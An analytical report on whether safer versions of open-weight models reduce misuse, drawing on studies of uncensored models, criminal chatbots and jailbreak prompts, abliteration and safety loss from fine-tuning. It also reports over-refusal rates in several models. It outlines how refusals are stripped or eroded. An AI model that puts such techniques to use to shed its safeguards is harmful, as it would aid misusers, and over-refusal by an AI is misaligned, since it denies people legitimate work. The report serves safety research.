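Muah.AI's deployer has little reason to adopt a safer model, because its customers pay $19.99 a month or more for role-play that other services restrict. Lin and colleagues found 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text. Of the 65 whose underlying models they identified, 52 used at least one open-weight model they classed as uncensored. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

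Uptake of the safer version in such products is probably close to zero. The publisher of a raw model could require deployers to use the safer version as a condition of the licence, but these deployers might well ignore it, since 25 of the 52 applications were already using a model commercially in breach of its licence.

That leaves ordinary products, whose deployers may not have given the model much thought. A scan by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, published in January 2026, gives some idea of what deployers run when nobody supervises them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that over 293 days the companies found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, so many owners may have exposed it by mistake.

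At least 201 of these computers, or 0.11%, had standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to disregard its safeguards. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could see the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) for only about a quarter of the models, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. If the prompts were visible on a quarter of the computers, the rate among those was nearer 0.5%. That figure is approximate because a computer can hold several models.

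Newsmax also reports that the researchers judged 7.5% of the visible system prompts could enable harmful activity. That figure is much higher, presumably because it covers any instructions that might lead to harm, while the count of 201 covers only computers with a standard uncensored text.

Neither figure measures how many deployers use a stripped model. A stripped model doesn't need an instruction to disregard its safeguards, and an ordinary model may still refuse when given one. The scan also doesn't reliably show how many people use each computer. It found 36% of the computers only once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations. A commercial app normally keeps its model behind its own server, where this kind of scan wouldn't find it.

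The scan is better evidence that deployers make similar choices. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the top three however SentinelLABS weighted the count, and a single compressed format appeared on 48% of the computers. Deployers evidently choose well-known models in whatever form is easiest to run. This fits the low download counts for the safer R1 versions.

An aligned derivative can add less when the original model already refuses most harmful requests. The Llama and Gemma chat models tested earlier refused nearly all the plainly worded ones. Many of the computers in the scan may run models like these, although some of the "Llama" models are probably altered copies. Only deployers running a model that complies with harmful requests, such as Mistral 7B or R1, could make a difference by switching, and the scan doesn't show how many of them have products with many users.

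A deployer who downloads the safer version may also keep the original. The average number of models per computer rose from three in March to four by the end of the year, and 40,694 computers held both a Llama and a Qwen2 model. If a product lets users switch between its models, adding a safer one changes little for users who want to avoid it.

People with some technical skill can also use these exposed computers without their owners' permission. SentinelLABS notes that the attacker pays nothing while the owner pays for the electricity. An intruder who finds a safer version on one computer can try the next, so the owner's choice of model does not limit intruders the way it limits an app's customers. The number of exposed computers is probably growing. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports a rise of more than 60% in nine months, though for AI tools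 in general and not just Ollama.

### Casual misusers and what they do after a refusal

Casual misusers choose their own model but have no serious plan that depends on it. One might want a cruel message to send to an ex-partner, and another might be curious whether the model will explain how to pick a lock or steal a car. After a refusal, they can give up, reword the request, or switch to another model.

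No published study seems to have followed people after a language model refused a harmful request and recorded whether they gave up, reworded the request or switched to a different app. A company's logs could show how many people reword a request and how many stop typing, but not whether those who stop have given up or switched apps. Tests of rewording measure how well it works, but not how many people try it.

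Even a small obstacle could plausibly prevent some misuse. After a refusal, a person has to decide again whether they want what they asked for, and someone who asked in anger may have calmed down by the time they find another model.

The market for criminal chatbots offers some support for this. WormGPT, a chatbot sold on underground forums in 2023 for about €109 a month, was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a model that anyone could download for free. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments to its seller, worth $28,325 in under two months. So even people looking for help with crime paid a good deal to avoid setting up a model themselves. Some of them may have got nothing, since the researchers also paid for WormGPT and never received access.

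One objection is that a refusal hardly stops a misuser if a compliant model is easy to reach. Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people share chatbots they have made. Anyone could open one and ask for malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages. Most had a jailbreak prompt built in, so the user didn't have to write one. The 73 on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the same site.

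That comes to roughly 774,000 uses, which shows that a ready-made alternative can attract a lot of use. But it doesn't show that people switch to these chatbots after an ordinary one refuses a request. Many may have gone straight to them, and a few heavy users could account for much of the total. FlowGPT's visitors had also come to a site for sharing prompts, so they probably knew more than most people about getting round refusals.

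These chatbots were not very reliable, either. Most ran on models trained to refuse, and the built-in prompts often failed to override that training. When the researchers asked for phishing pages, the chatbots on FlowGPT declined 48% of the time on ethical grounds, and those on Poe declined 55% of the time. A person who switches to one of the stripped models now available is much less likely to be refused again.

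Switching to an uncensored model takes almost no effort when the same product offers both censored and uncensored models. Of the 52 web applications in the 2025 study, 71% also offered a closed model or one that Lin and colleagues classed as censored. A user who meets a refusal in such an application can pick another model from a menu without creating a new account or installing anything. If every product worked like this, nearly all casual misusers would return to an uncensored model.

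The estimated return rate of 40% to 90% is meant to cover both people who regularly use sexual role-play, who may pay for a service that never refuses, and people who want a single abusive message. The lower end rests more on a guess that many people won't make the effort to return than on evidence.

Judging by downloads of the safer R1 versions, few casual misusers would ever use a safer version, so it would prevent little of their misuse even if better evidence showed that few return to the original model after a refusal. At 2% uptake, even if every casual misuser gave up at the first refusal, the safer version could prevent at most 2% of their assisted attempts.

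### Determined actors

In 2023, most of the criminal services that researchers could examine did not use stripped open-weight models. The sceptics' argument would suggest otherwise, since these models are free, private and compliant. The 2024 study by Lin and colleagues covers 212 malicious services built on eight underlying models. Of these services, 198 are free chatbots and 14 are paid services advertised on underground markets and forums.

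Of the 198 free chatbots, 196 ran on commercial models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests: 174 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 16 on Anthropic's Claude models and six on GPT-4. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight role-play model. These figures don't measure the share of AI-assisted crime that uses guarded models, because people could build only on the models that Poe and FlowGPT supplied.

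The paid services could have used open-weight models, but most of those whose models were identified also used hosted ones. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and identified the models behind seven. Six used OpenAI models, and one, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. Three of the six ran on older OpenAI models that would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, and all three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. A developer can't shut down a service that runs on downloaded weights by retiring the model.

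Open-weight models were also weaker in 2023. In the researchers' tests, the two open-weight models were worse at writing malicious code and at phishing than OpenAI's older models. As open-weight models improved, criminals had less reason to rent a hosted model.

For a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of models they had classed as uncensored, and found 32 listings that mentioned 61 such models. About 20 promoted a service. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services like WormGPT, and one shared a script for doing so. The sample is too small to show how common such help is, but it does show how one skilled person can make up for other people's lack of skill.

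The same study counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, but about three-quarters of them are compressed copies, so the total may be weaker evidence that misusers want models without refusals than it looks. The researchers started with models and training datasets that people had openly described as uncensored or safety-tuned. They linked these to 17,104 candidate models according to which was made from which, and trained a classifier to label the rest. For instance, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored model on a toxic dataset would probably count as uncensored. The classifier matched 98.85% of the existing labels for models.

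However, this study's "uncensored" category includes models that never had refusals. The most popular is Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral's unmodified base checkpoint, with nearly 20 million downloads. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular account for 85 million of these, including 50 million for five base checkpoints. Two of the other five are Mistral's own chat models.

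So these downloads are mainly evidence of demand for raw models, and much of that demand is innocent. Developers build on base checkpoints, and researchers use them in experiments.

More recent evidence shows attackers using models with safeguards even though many open models would comply with their requests. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from the attackers' own machines. These attackers were using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, which all give access to hosted models with safeguards. SentinelLABS notes that the companies behind such models have also reported finding criminals and state-sponsored groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and breaking into networks.

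This evidence doesn't show what share of attackers prefer models with safeguards. Biasini studied misuse of cloud-based AI, and companies that host models can report only what happens on their own services. Neither source would include attackers who run only local models with the safeguards removed.

Counts of terrorism cases also don't separate ordinary chatbots from models stripped of their safeguards. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker had recorded more than 30 cases in which someone used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, but a link to a death doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI. The tracker probably lags behind events, because many cases become public only when someone is arrested or tried.

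Attackers accept the refusals of a hosted model because it is more capable or more convenient than what they could run themselves. An aligned derivative offers neither advantage, so their use of guarded models doesn't suggest they would adopt one. A few determined actors might use one by accident, for example inside a product they had broken into, which is why the estimate for their uptake goes up to 1% rather than being zero.

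A safer version also can't stop attackers who already use hosted models, because they don't use the original open model. If most serious misuse happens on hosted services, the safer version reduces serious harm even less than its low uptake among determined actors suggests.

Some people with criminal plans use whatever model comes with a product, as ordinary app users do. WormGPT's customers, for example, presumably didn't choose its model. The seller did, and a safer version would reach these customers only if the seller switched to it. That would ruin the business, which depends on the model complying with criminal requests.

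### When a model helps and the attempt still fails

A determined actor who gets help from a model may still fail. Lin and colleagues asked nine criminal services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. The researchers also showed people a mixture of real and phishing emails. Participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of those from before GPT-3.5.

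Those tests are from 2023, and models have become much better at hacking since then, as GLM-5.3's browser exploits show. Laboratory biology may be different, because a novice needs practical skills as well as information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a glowing protein. Of the participants, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

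The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models helped with some tasks. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them than of the others got that far. But they struggled to assemble DNA, for which the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

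So few people completed the three tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete them. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

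This estimate gives a rough limit on how many successes refusals could prevent among novices like these. If a model's help multiplies their success rate by 1.42, about 30% of the successes among those with a model are due to that help, so refusing all of it would prevent at most 30% of those successes. The limit is 62% at the top of the estimate's range and zero at the bottom. In practice an aligned derivative would prevent far fewer, because a determined novice could go back to the raw model.

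The limit may be too low for today's models, which are more capable than those of mid-2025. The participants also had only four hours of training in using a model, and 40% of those with access to one never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. But the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

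The misuse that an aligned derivative is most likely to prevent takes much less further work once the misuser has the model's help. For example, a teenager who gets 30 abusive messages from a chatbot only has to send them. Preventing one assisted attempt by a product user is therefore more likely to prevent harm, though the harm is usually less serious.

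## How a safer version can add to misuse

Publishing a safer version of an open model can cause misuse that would not otherwise have happened. It can give people who remove refusals a better model to start from, or push legitimate users towards models with their refusals removed. Deployers can also use it as an excuse to drop other protections. The safer version's refusals can wear off when a deployer adapts it, though this often only cancels its benefit and doesn't add misuse.

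### A better model to strip

A base model is awkward to misuse because it does not reliably follow instructions. To make a safer version, developers have to train it to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. If someone then removes the refusals, the model still follows instructions, so it is easier to misuse than the base model.

Tests of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) give some idea of the size of this effect. On knowledge and reasoning, the base checkpoint scored 13.5 points below Meta's chat version, while an abliterated copy of the chat version scored only 1.9 points below it. The abliterated copy had therefore kept most of what Meta's further training had added. But this is one very small model, and the copy's safety score was also only 1.9 points below the chat version's, so abliteration may not have removed many of its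 refusals.

A publisher that releases the instruction data for its safer version could also add to misuse, even if nobody could remove that version's refusals. Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) describes making chat models that rarely refuse by training a base checkpoint on the instruction data behind existing aligned models. This method doesn't require removing refusals from the aligned models themselves.

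A safer version adds little to misuse if a capable chat version already exists. Misusers can remove the safeguards from that chat version instead, and it probably follows instructions better than a small team's derivative. Even without a chat version, people with some skill can train a base checkpoint on public instruction data, so the derivative mainly saves them work. The added risk is substantial only when the base checkpoint is clearly more capable than the chat models people can already download. Derivatives of R1 add no risk of this kind because R1 was a capable chat model from the start.

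### Legitimate users who move to stripped models

A safer version can add to misuse by mistakenly refusing harmless requests. If enough people annoyed by these refusals switch to models with the safeguards removed, volunteers have more reason to make convenient copies of those models, which misusers can also find and install. Someone who installed such a model to write a horror story could also use it later to threaten a neighbour.

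Hartford's essay is an early statement of why people want such models. He accepted that public chatbots should refuse some requests, but gave four reasons for also having uncensored models. He argued that existing refusals reflected American culture and politics, and that other groups should be able to have models that suit them. He also said refusals interfered with legal uses, such as erotic role-play and writing novels with violent characters. He believed people should decide what their own computers do, and that anyone who wanted to add their own values to a model needed one without somebody else's built in.

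Only the complaint about legal uses is mainly about mistaken refusals, so a derivative that made fewer of those mistakes would not satisfy people with the other three complaints. Hartford also created Dolphin, the family of models behind 30% of the applications counted in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. His objections to refusals thus led to models that many other people use, some of them for crime.

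More recent users give similar reasons. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models at home. Members complained that the safety filters on companies' closed models were "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Their uses for uncensored models included horror stories and erotic role-play. The researchers chose threads with many comments, so the results show which reasons people give but not how common each one is.

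The developer of the automated tool for removing refusals told NPR that he objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended his tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a tool can reach people whose purposes differ from its developer's.

These complaints are mostly about companies' own models, which can refuse often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models with prompts about biological research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times. DeepSeek's R1 refused none of the test's prompts, harmless or not, in their standard wording. A biologist whom Claude refuses could use R1 and would not need a stripped model.

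If an aligned derivative refuses a request, the user can go back to the raw model, provided it is a usable chat model. People are more likely to try a model stripped of its safeguards if the raw model is a base checkpoint, or if they are using an app and don't know which model the app used before.

Mistaken refusals are also partly avoidable. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight chat models on prompts including harmless ones that look harmful. Each model refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of those harmless prompts. Models' refusal rates on harmless prompts had almost no correlation with their compliance rates on harmful ones (r = −0.03). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complying with 0.16% of the harmful ones. The compliance figures are less certain than the refusal figures because they varied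 considerably with the model used to judge the answers.

That comparison covers models from many developers, some with large budgets, so it doesn't show that a small team can avoid mistaken refusals when it retrains someone else's model. RealSafe-R1 refused more safe prompts than the original model at every size. For the 8B model, Zhang and colleagues found that outright refusals rose from 6.8% to 35.6% on a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

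So few people download safer versions of R1 that their mistaken refusals can hardly have increased the use of stripped models. The risk would be greater if a popular product adopted a safer version that refused too many harmless requests. If 50,000 legitimate users had such requests refused and 1% of them installed a stripped model in response, stripped models would gain 500 users, though most would presumably never use one for anything harmful.

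### Deployers who drop other protections

A deployer who adopts a model labelled "safe" may decide they no longer need a separate filter. Filters cost money to run and block some harmless requests, so the deployer has a reason to remove one.

There is little evidence that safety labels lead developers to remove filters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that most well-intentioned developers are "likely unaware" when fine-tuning has made their model less safe, but this is an untested assumption. Even if it is right, it would not show that developers remove filters because of a label.

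If a deployer drops its filter after switching to a safer version, the harm depends on how the safer version compares with the filter. DeepSeek's own filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two thirds. On harmful prompts from real chats, RealSafe's 7B model cut full compliance by 69%, so it might roughly replace such a filter, but the 32B model cut it by only 36%.

Suppose a filter also removed two thirds of the harmful answers to these real prompts. The original 32B model with the filter would then comply with about 17% of the prompts, while RealSafe's 32B model without it would comply with 32%. A deployer who replaced the filter with the safer model would nearly double the number of harmful requests answered. Using both might reduce compliance to about 11%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different tests.

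The derivative could still reduce misuse overall. Switching to RealSafe's 32B model lowers compliance by 18 percentage points in a product that never had a filter, but raises it by about 15 points in a product that drops a filter as good as DeepSeek's when it switches. If these were the only two kinds of product that switched, the derivative would increase misuse overall only if products that had dropped a filter received more than about 55% of the misuse attempts on it.

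A filter can also flag conversations for the deployer to review, which helps catch users who keep rewording a refused request. A deployer who drops the filter may lose these flags too, unless they monitor refusals some other way.

Even a careful deployer may get a less safe model than the safety score suggests if they use a higher temperature than the publisher did in its tests. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, and Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama-based models fulfilled more harmful requests, on average, when they raised it.

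This risk is greatest among deployers who already take some care, because those without a filter have no filter to remove. Firms that use a platform's default filter are less likely to lose it, because switching models doesn't necessarily turn it off.

### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

Deployers often fine-tune a model for their own task, such as answering customers' questions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary of the work, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

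Fraser and colleagues got the same result with newer models. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two sets of about 14,600 harmless questions and answers, then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Compliance with these requests rose substantially in every case. It rose much less when they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, so the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers seems to cause most of the increase.

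In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an aligned derivative. They gave two chat models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned the original and safer versions on harmless instructions. In some runs they changed all the weights. In others they used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered unsafely.

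| Model and later fine-tuning | Original chat model | With 256 safety examples | With 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, all weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, all weights, 100 examples | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
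| Qwen, LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

In eight of the 12 comparisons after fine-tuning, the version with extra safety training complied more than the original did after the same fine-tuning. In those cases, fine-tuning did more than cancel the benefit of the extra safety training. A deployer who adapted the safer version could therefore end up with a less safe product than one who adapted the original.

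The smaller differences may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues averaged only two runs for each result, and Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a model's harmful compliance from 73% to 82%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap as large as 24.5% versus 2.4%.

Training all the weights on 100 examples also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. A competent deployer would probably notice that drop. With LoRA the score fell only to 68.2, so the LoRA results are a better guide to what a deployer might put into a product without realising that anything was wrong.

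Guo and colleagues traced the lost refusals mainly to the network's last layer. The fine-tuned Llama model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it. When they copied the last layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing.

This explains why the damage is easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Han and Takahashi repair the damage without further training. They use the original chat model to compute a small change to the weights, then apply it to fine-tunes of that model. This raised safety scores on their Llama models by about 8.5 points on average.

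The deployer still has to test the adapted model and find the problem. *SafeTune* (2026) provides software for the developer who did the fine-tuning to measure and repair this kind of damage. Its licence allows free use for research and audits, but commercial use requires a separate licence.

Published fine-tunes have lost less safety than those in laboratory experiments. Han and Takahashi found that eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat model, or about 3.1 points lower without the base checkpoint, which was one of the eight. One fine-tune scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's model, and another scored 14.2 points lower. Four fine-tunes of a small Qwen model showed no average loss. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, whose makers may have been more careful than most.

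Deployers could therefore lose anywhere from none to nearly all of the added safety, and they can't tell how much without testing. In the earlier worked example, suppose half of the product users' attempts that met the derivative went through copies that had become as compliant as the raw model. The derivative would then prevent about 44 attempts in that group instead of about 88.

### Comparing added and prevented misuse

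As far as misuse goes, a safer version of a model is worth publishing if it prevents more harm than it adds. An attempt it assists counts as added misuse only if the person would not have got help without it. If fine-tuning removes some of its refusals, it prevents fewer attempts, but this adds misuse only where the fine-tuned safer version complies more than a fine-tuned original would have.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a publisher makes a good aligned derivative of a base checkpoint that previously had only poor chat versions, and several products switch to it from those versions. In a year, this prevents 40 assisted attempts by product users, each of which would have done one unit of harm. But some products drop their filters, which adds 12 similar attempts, and people who moved to stripped models after mistaken refusals add three more. Someone also strips the derivative,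 creating a one-in-ten chance that a determined actor gets help they could not have had before. That help would lead to 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units.

| Expected effect on harm, in units | Wide uptake | One tenth of that uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented attempts | −40 | −4 |
| Dropped filters | +12 | +1.2 |
| Users who moved to stripped models | +3 | +0.3 |
| Stripped copy of the derivative | +10 | +10 |
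| Total | −15 | +7.5 |

With wide uptake, the derivative reduces harm by 15 units. With a tenth of that uptake, it increases harm by 7.5 units, because a determined actor needs only one stripped copy, no matter how few deployers use the derivative. A publisher working from a base checkpoint therefore needs good reason to expect wide uptake. If the raw model were already a capable chat model, the stripped copy would add no harm, and the derivative would reduce harm by 25 units with wide uptake and 2.5 with low uptake.

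## How to publish a safer version and test its effect

A publisher's options depend on whether it made the raw model. A third party, such as a university group, starts after the raw model is public, so it can only add a safer alternative. The original developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests before release and never publish a less safe version. Both have to decide how much capability to give up, when to release and in which formats. The third party also has to persuade deployers to switch from a model that already works for them.

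### Which raw model to start from

A safer version can prevent the most misuse if the raw model complies with many harmful requests and runs in products with many users. As an invented example, suppose product users make 100,000 misuse attempts a year on a popular model that complies with 5% of them, and 20,000 on a less popular model that complies with 80%. If every deployer switched to a safer version that refused every misuse attempt, this could prevent 5,000 assisted attempts a year on the popular model and 16,000 on the other. A publisher should therefore measure compliance before choosing a model for its popularity. Finding out which models products use is harder, and hosting services know more about this than anyone who sees only download counts.

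Starting from a weakly safeguarded chat model is less risky than starting from a base checkpoint, because misusers could remove the safeguards from a base checkpoint's derivative and have a better model than before. But a base checkpoint could also bring a larger benefit, since a good derivative may be the first version that deployers can use. Starting from a base checkpoint makes sense mainly when some deployers have already agreed to adopt the result, or when misusers can already get a chat model of similar quality.

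Most of the preventable misuse seems to come from product users, which is a reason to choose the larger models that companies host over the smaller ones that people run at home. Large models cost more to retrain, though, so a small research group may have to choose a size it can afford.

### How much capability to give up

Nobody seems to have measured how much capability deployers will give up for a safer model. A publisher can still work out how much uptake it can afford to lose. Prevented misuse is proportional to s × (p − q), so extra safety training that lowers q to a new value, q′, is worthwhile only if:

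**new uptake ÷ old uptake > (p − q) ÷ (p − q′)**

In the earlier worked example, p was 0.80 and q was 0.19. Lowering q to 0.10 would widen the gap between them from 0.61 to 0.70, which is worthwhile only if uptake falls by less than 13%. Even a model that refused every harmful request would not be worthwhile if uptake fell by 24%. These limits assume that the deployers who stay away have typical users, and that people are equally likely to go elsewhere after a refusal from either version.

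The publisher has little room for error, because one large product could account for more than 13% of a derivative's users. A sensible rule is to stop modifying the model before a deployer would notice lost capability on its own task. The publisher should test programming separately from general knowledge, since programming suffered most in the safer versions of R1. Mistaken refusals also count as lost capability, and a deployer's customers will probably complain about them sooner than about slightly weaker mathematics.

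The model's download page should give all these results, including the bad ones, for both the safer version and the original. If it gives no figures for mistaken refusals, a deployer has to run its own tests or adopt the safer version without knowing how often they happen, and staying with the original is easier than doing either.

### When to release, and in which formats

Releasing the safer version early helps because deployers rarely have a reason to replace a model that works. If deployers chose a model at an even rate over a year and never switched, a safer version released three months late would miss a quarter of them. The real loss is probably larger, since many deployers try a new model in its first weeks. A third party can save time by preparing its training data and tests before the original comes out, then reusing them whenever the developer publishes an update.

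Publishing early is not enough to get a safer version used, as Enkrypt's early but little-used version of R1 shows. The test for mistaken refusals is still worth doing, because a third party loses some uptake by delaying but may lose more by publishing a poor first version. Stability AI loosened Stable Diffusion 2.0's training-data filter within weeks, but by then users had already decided that the model was bad at drawing people.

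The publisher should supply compressed copies on the day of release, in the formats that home users and small deployers already run. It can't rely on volunteers to make them, because they made few such copies of the safer R1 versions.

Each compressed copy needs its own safety test. Compression usually works by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety. A publisher that tests only the full-size model may report a value of q that doesn't apply to the copy most people download. The page should also recommend the settings, such as temperature, that the publisher used in its tests.

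### How to become the default

Few people will look for a safer version, so it has to be where they already get models. People tend to use models that are easy to get through a registry such as Ollama's, and probably also those listed in a hosting service's menu. The best place for the safer version is under the model family's plain name, which people type without thinking about versions.

The original developer can usually take that position itself by putting the safer model on its main download page and moving the older one to a page for researchers. A third party has to persuade whoever runs the registry or hosting service. Registries have some reason to resist, since a user who asks for DeepSeek's model and gets somebody else's may feel cheated. A clear label and an easy way to choose the original would reduce that problem, but would also let some misusers go back to it.

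A hosting service has more to gain, because fewer harmful answers could mean fewer abuse reports. A safer version of the same size also costs about the same to run. The main risk is that customers will leave over mistaken refusals. The service can limit this risk by changing the default only for new accounts, since existing customers may have built software around the original's behaviour.

One such agreement could matter more than downloads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handled 5% of product users' misuse attempts and that accounts opened in the past year made 40% of those. A new default for new accounts would then bring uptake among product users to about 2%, roughly twelve times the safer versions' share of downloads for the 7B R1 model.

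### What the original developer can do

A developer, unlike a third party, can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it. OpenAI did this with both sizes of gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss from OpenAI therefore gets the refusals, and there is no official version with weaker safeguards to go back to. Users can still remove the refusals, find a copy from which someone else has removed them, or use another model family.

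OpenAI also tested how dangerous the model would be without its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

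The biology version did slightly better on one test than o3, a model available only through OpenAI's service. It did worse on the others. The extra hacking training made little difference, mainly because the model failed at general skills such as managing its time. OpenAI had rated o3 below the level it calls "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

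Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1 with web browsing. Nobody had given the competing models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already public.

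That comparison suits a developer deciding whether to release a model at all. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, open models can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore argue that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Their results are from the summer of 2025, so a developer releasing a stronger model now would need new tests.

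A developer that is unsure can also release in stages, giving a small group access first, watching how they use the model, and improving the safeguards before anyone can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems* also discusses ways to give people part of a model, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's servers. Splitting a model slows it down because the two parts have to communicate as the model writes. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A third party gains much less from a staged release, since people who want to misuse the model and can't get into the trial can use the original. The third party's main reason to run a trial is to find harmless requests that its version refuses.

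### When tamper resistance matters

Tamper resistance makes it hard to remove a model's safeguards by changing its weights. It does very little to help a third party's safer version prevent misuse while an equally capable raw chat model is public, because misusers can download that model with less effort than it would take to remove the safer version's safeguards.

Tamper resistance matters when the derivative is better than anything a misuser could otherwise get. That can happen when the raw model is a base checkpoint, when a developer has published only the safety-tuned version, or when the publisher's training has made the derivative more capable than the original. In the earlier example of a base checkpoint with low uptake, publishing the derivative added 7.5 units of harm overall, and the risk of a stripped copy contributed 10 units. A defence would have to cut that risk by more than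 75% for publication to do more good than harm.

Current defences are unlikely to reach 75% against a skilled attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 attempts to find good settings for each kind. They counted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and for every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74.

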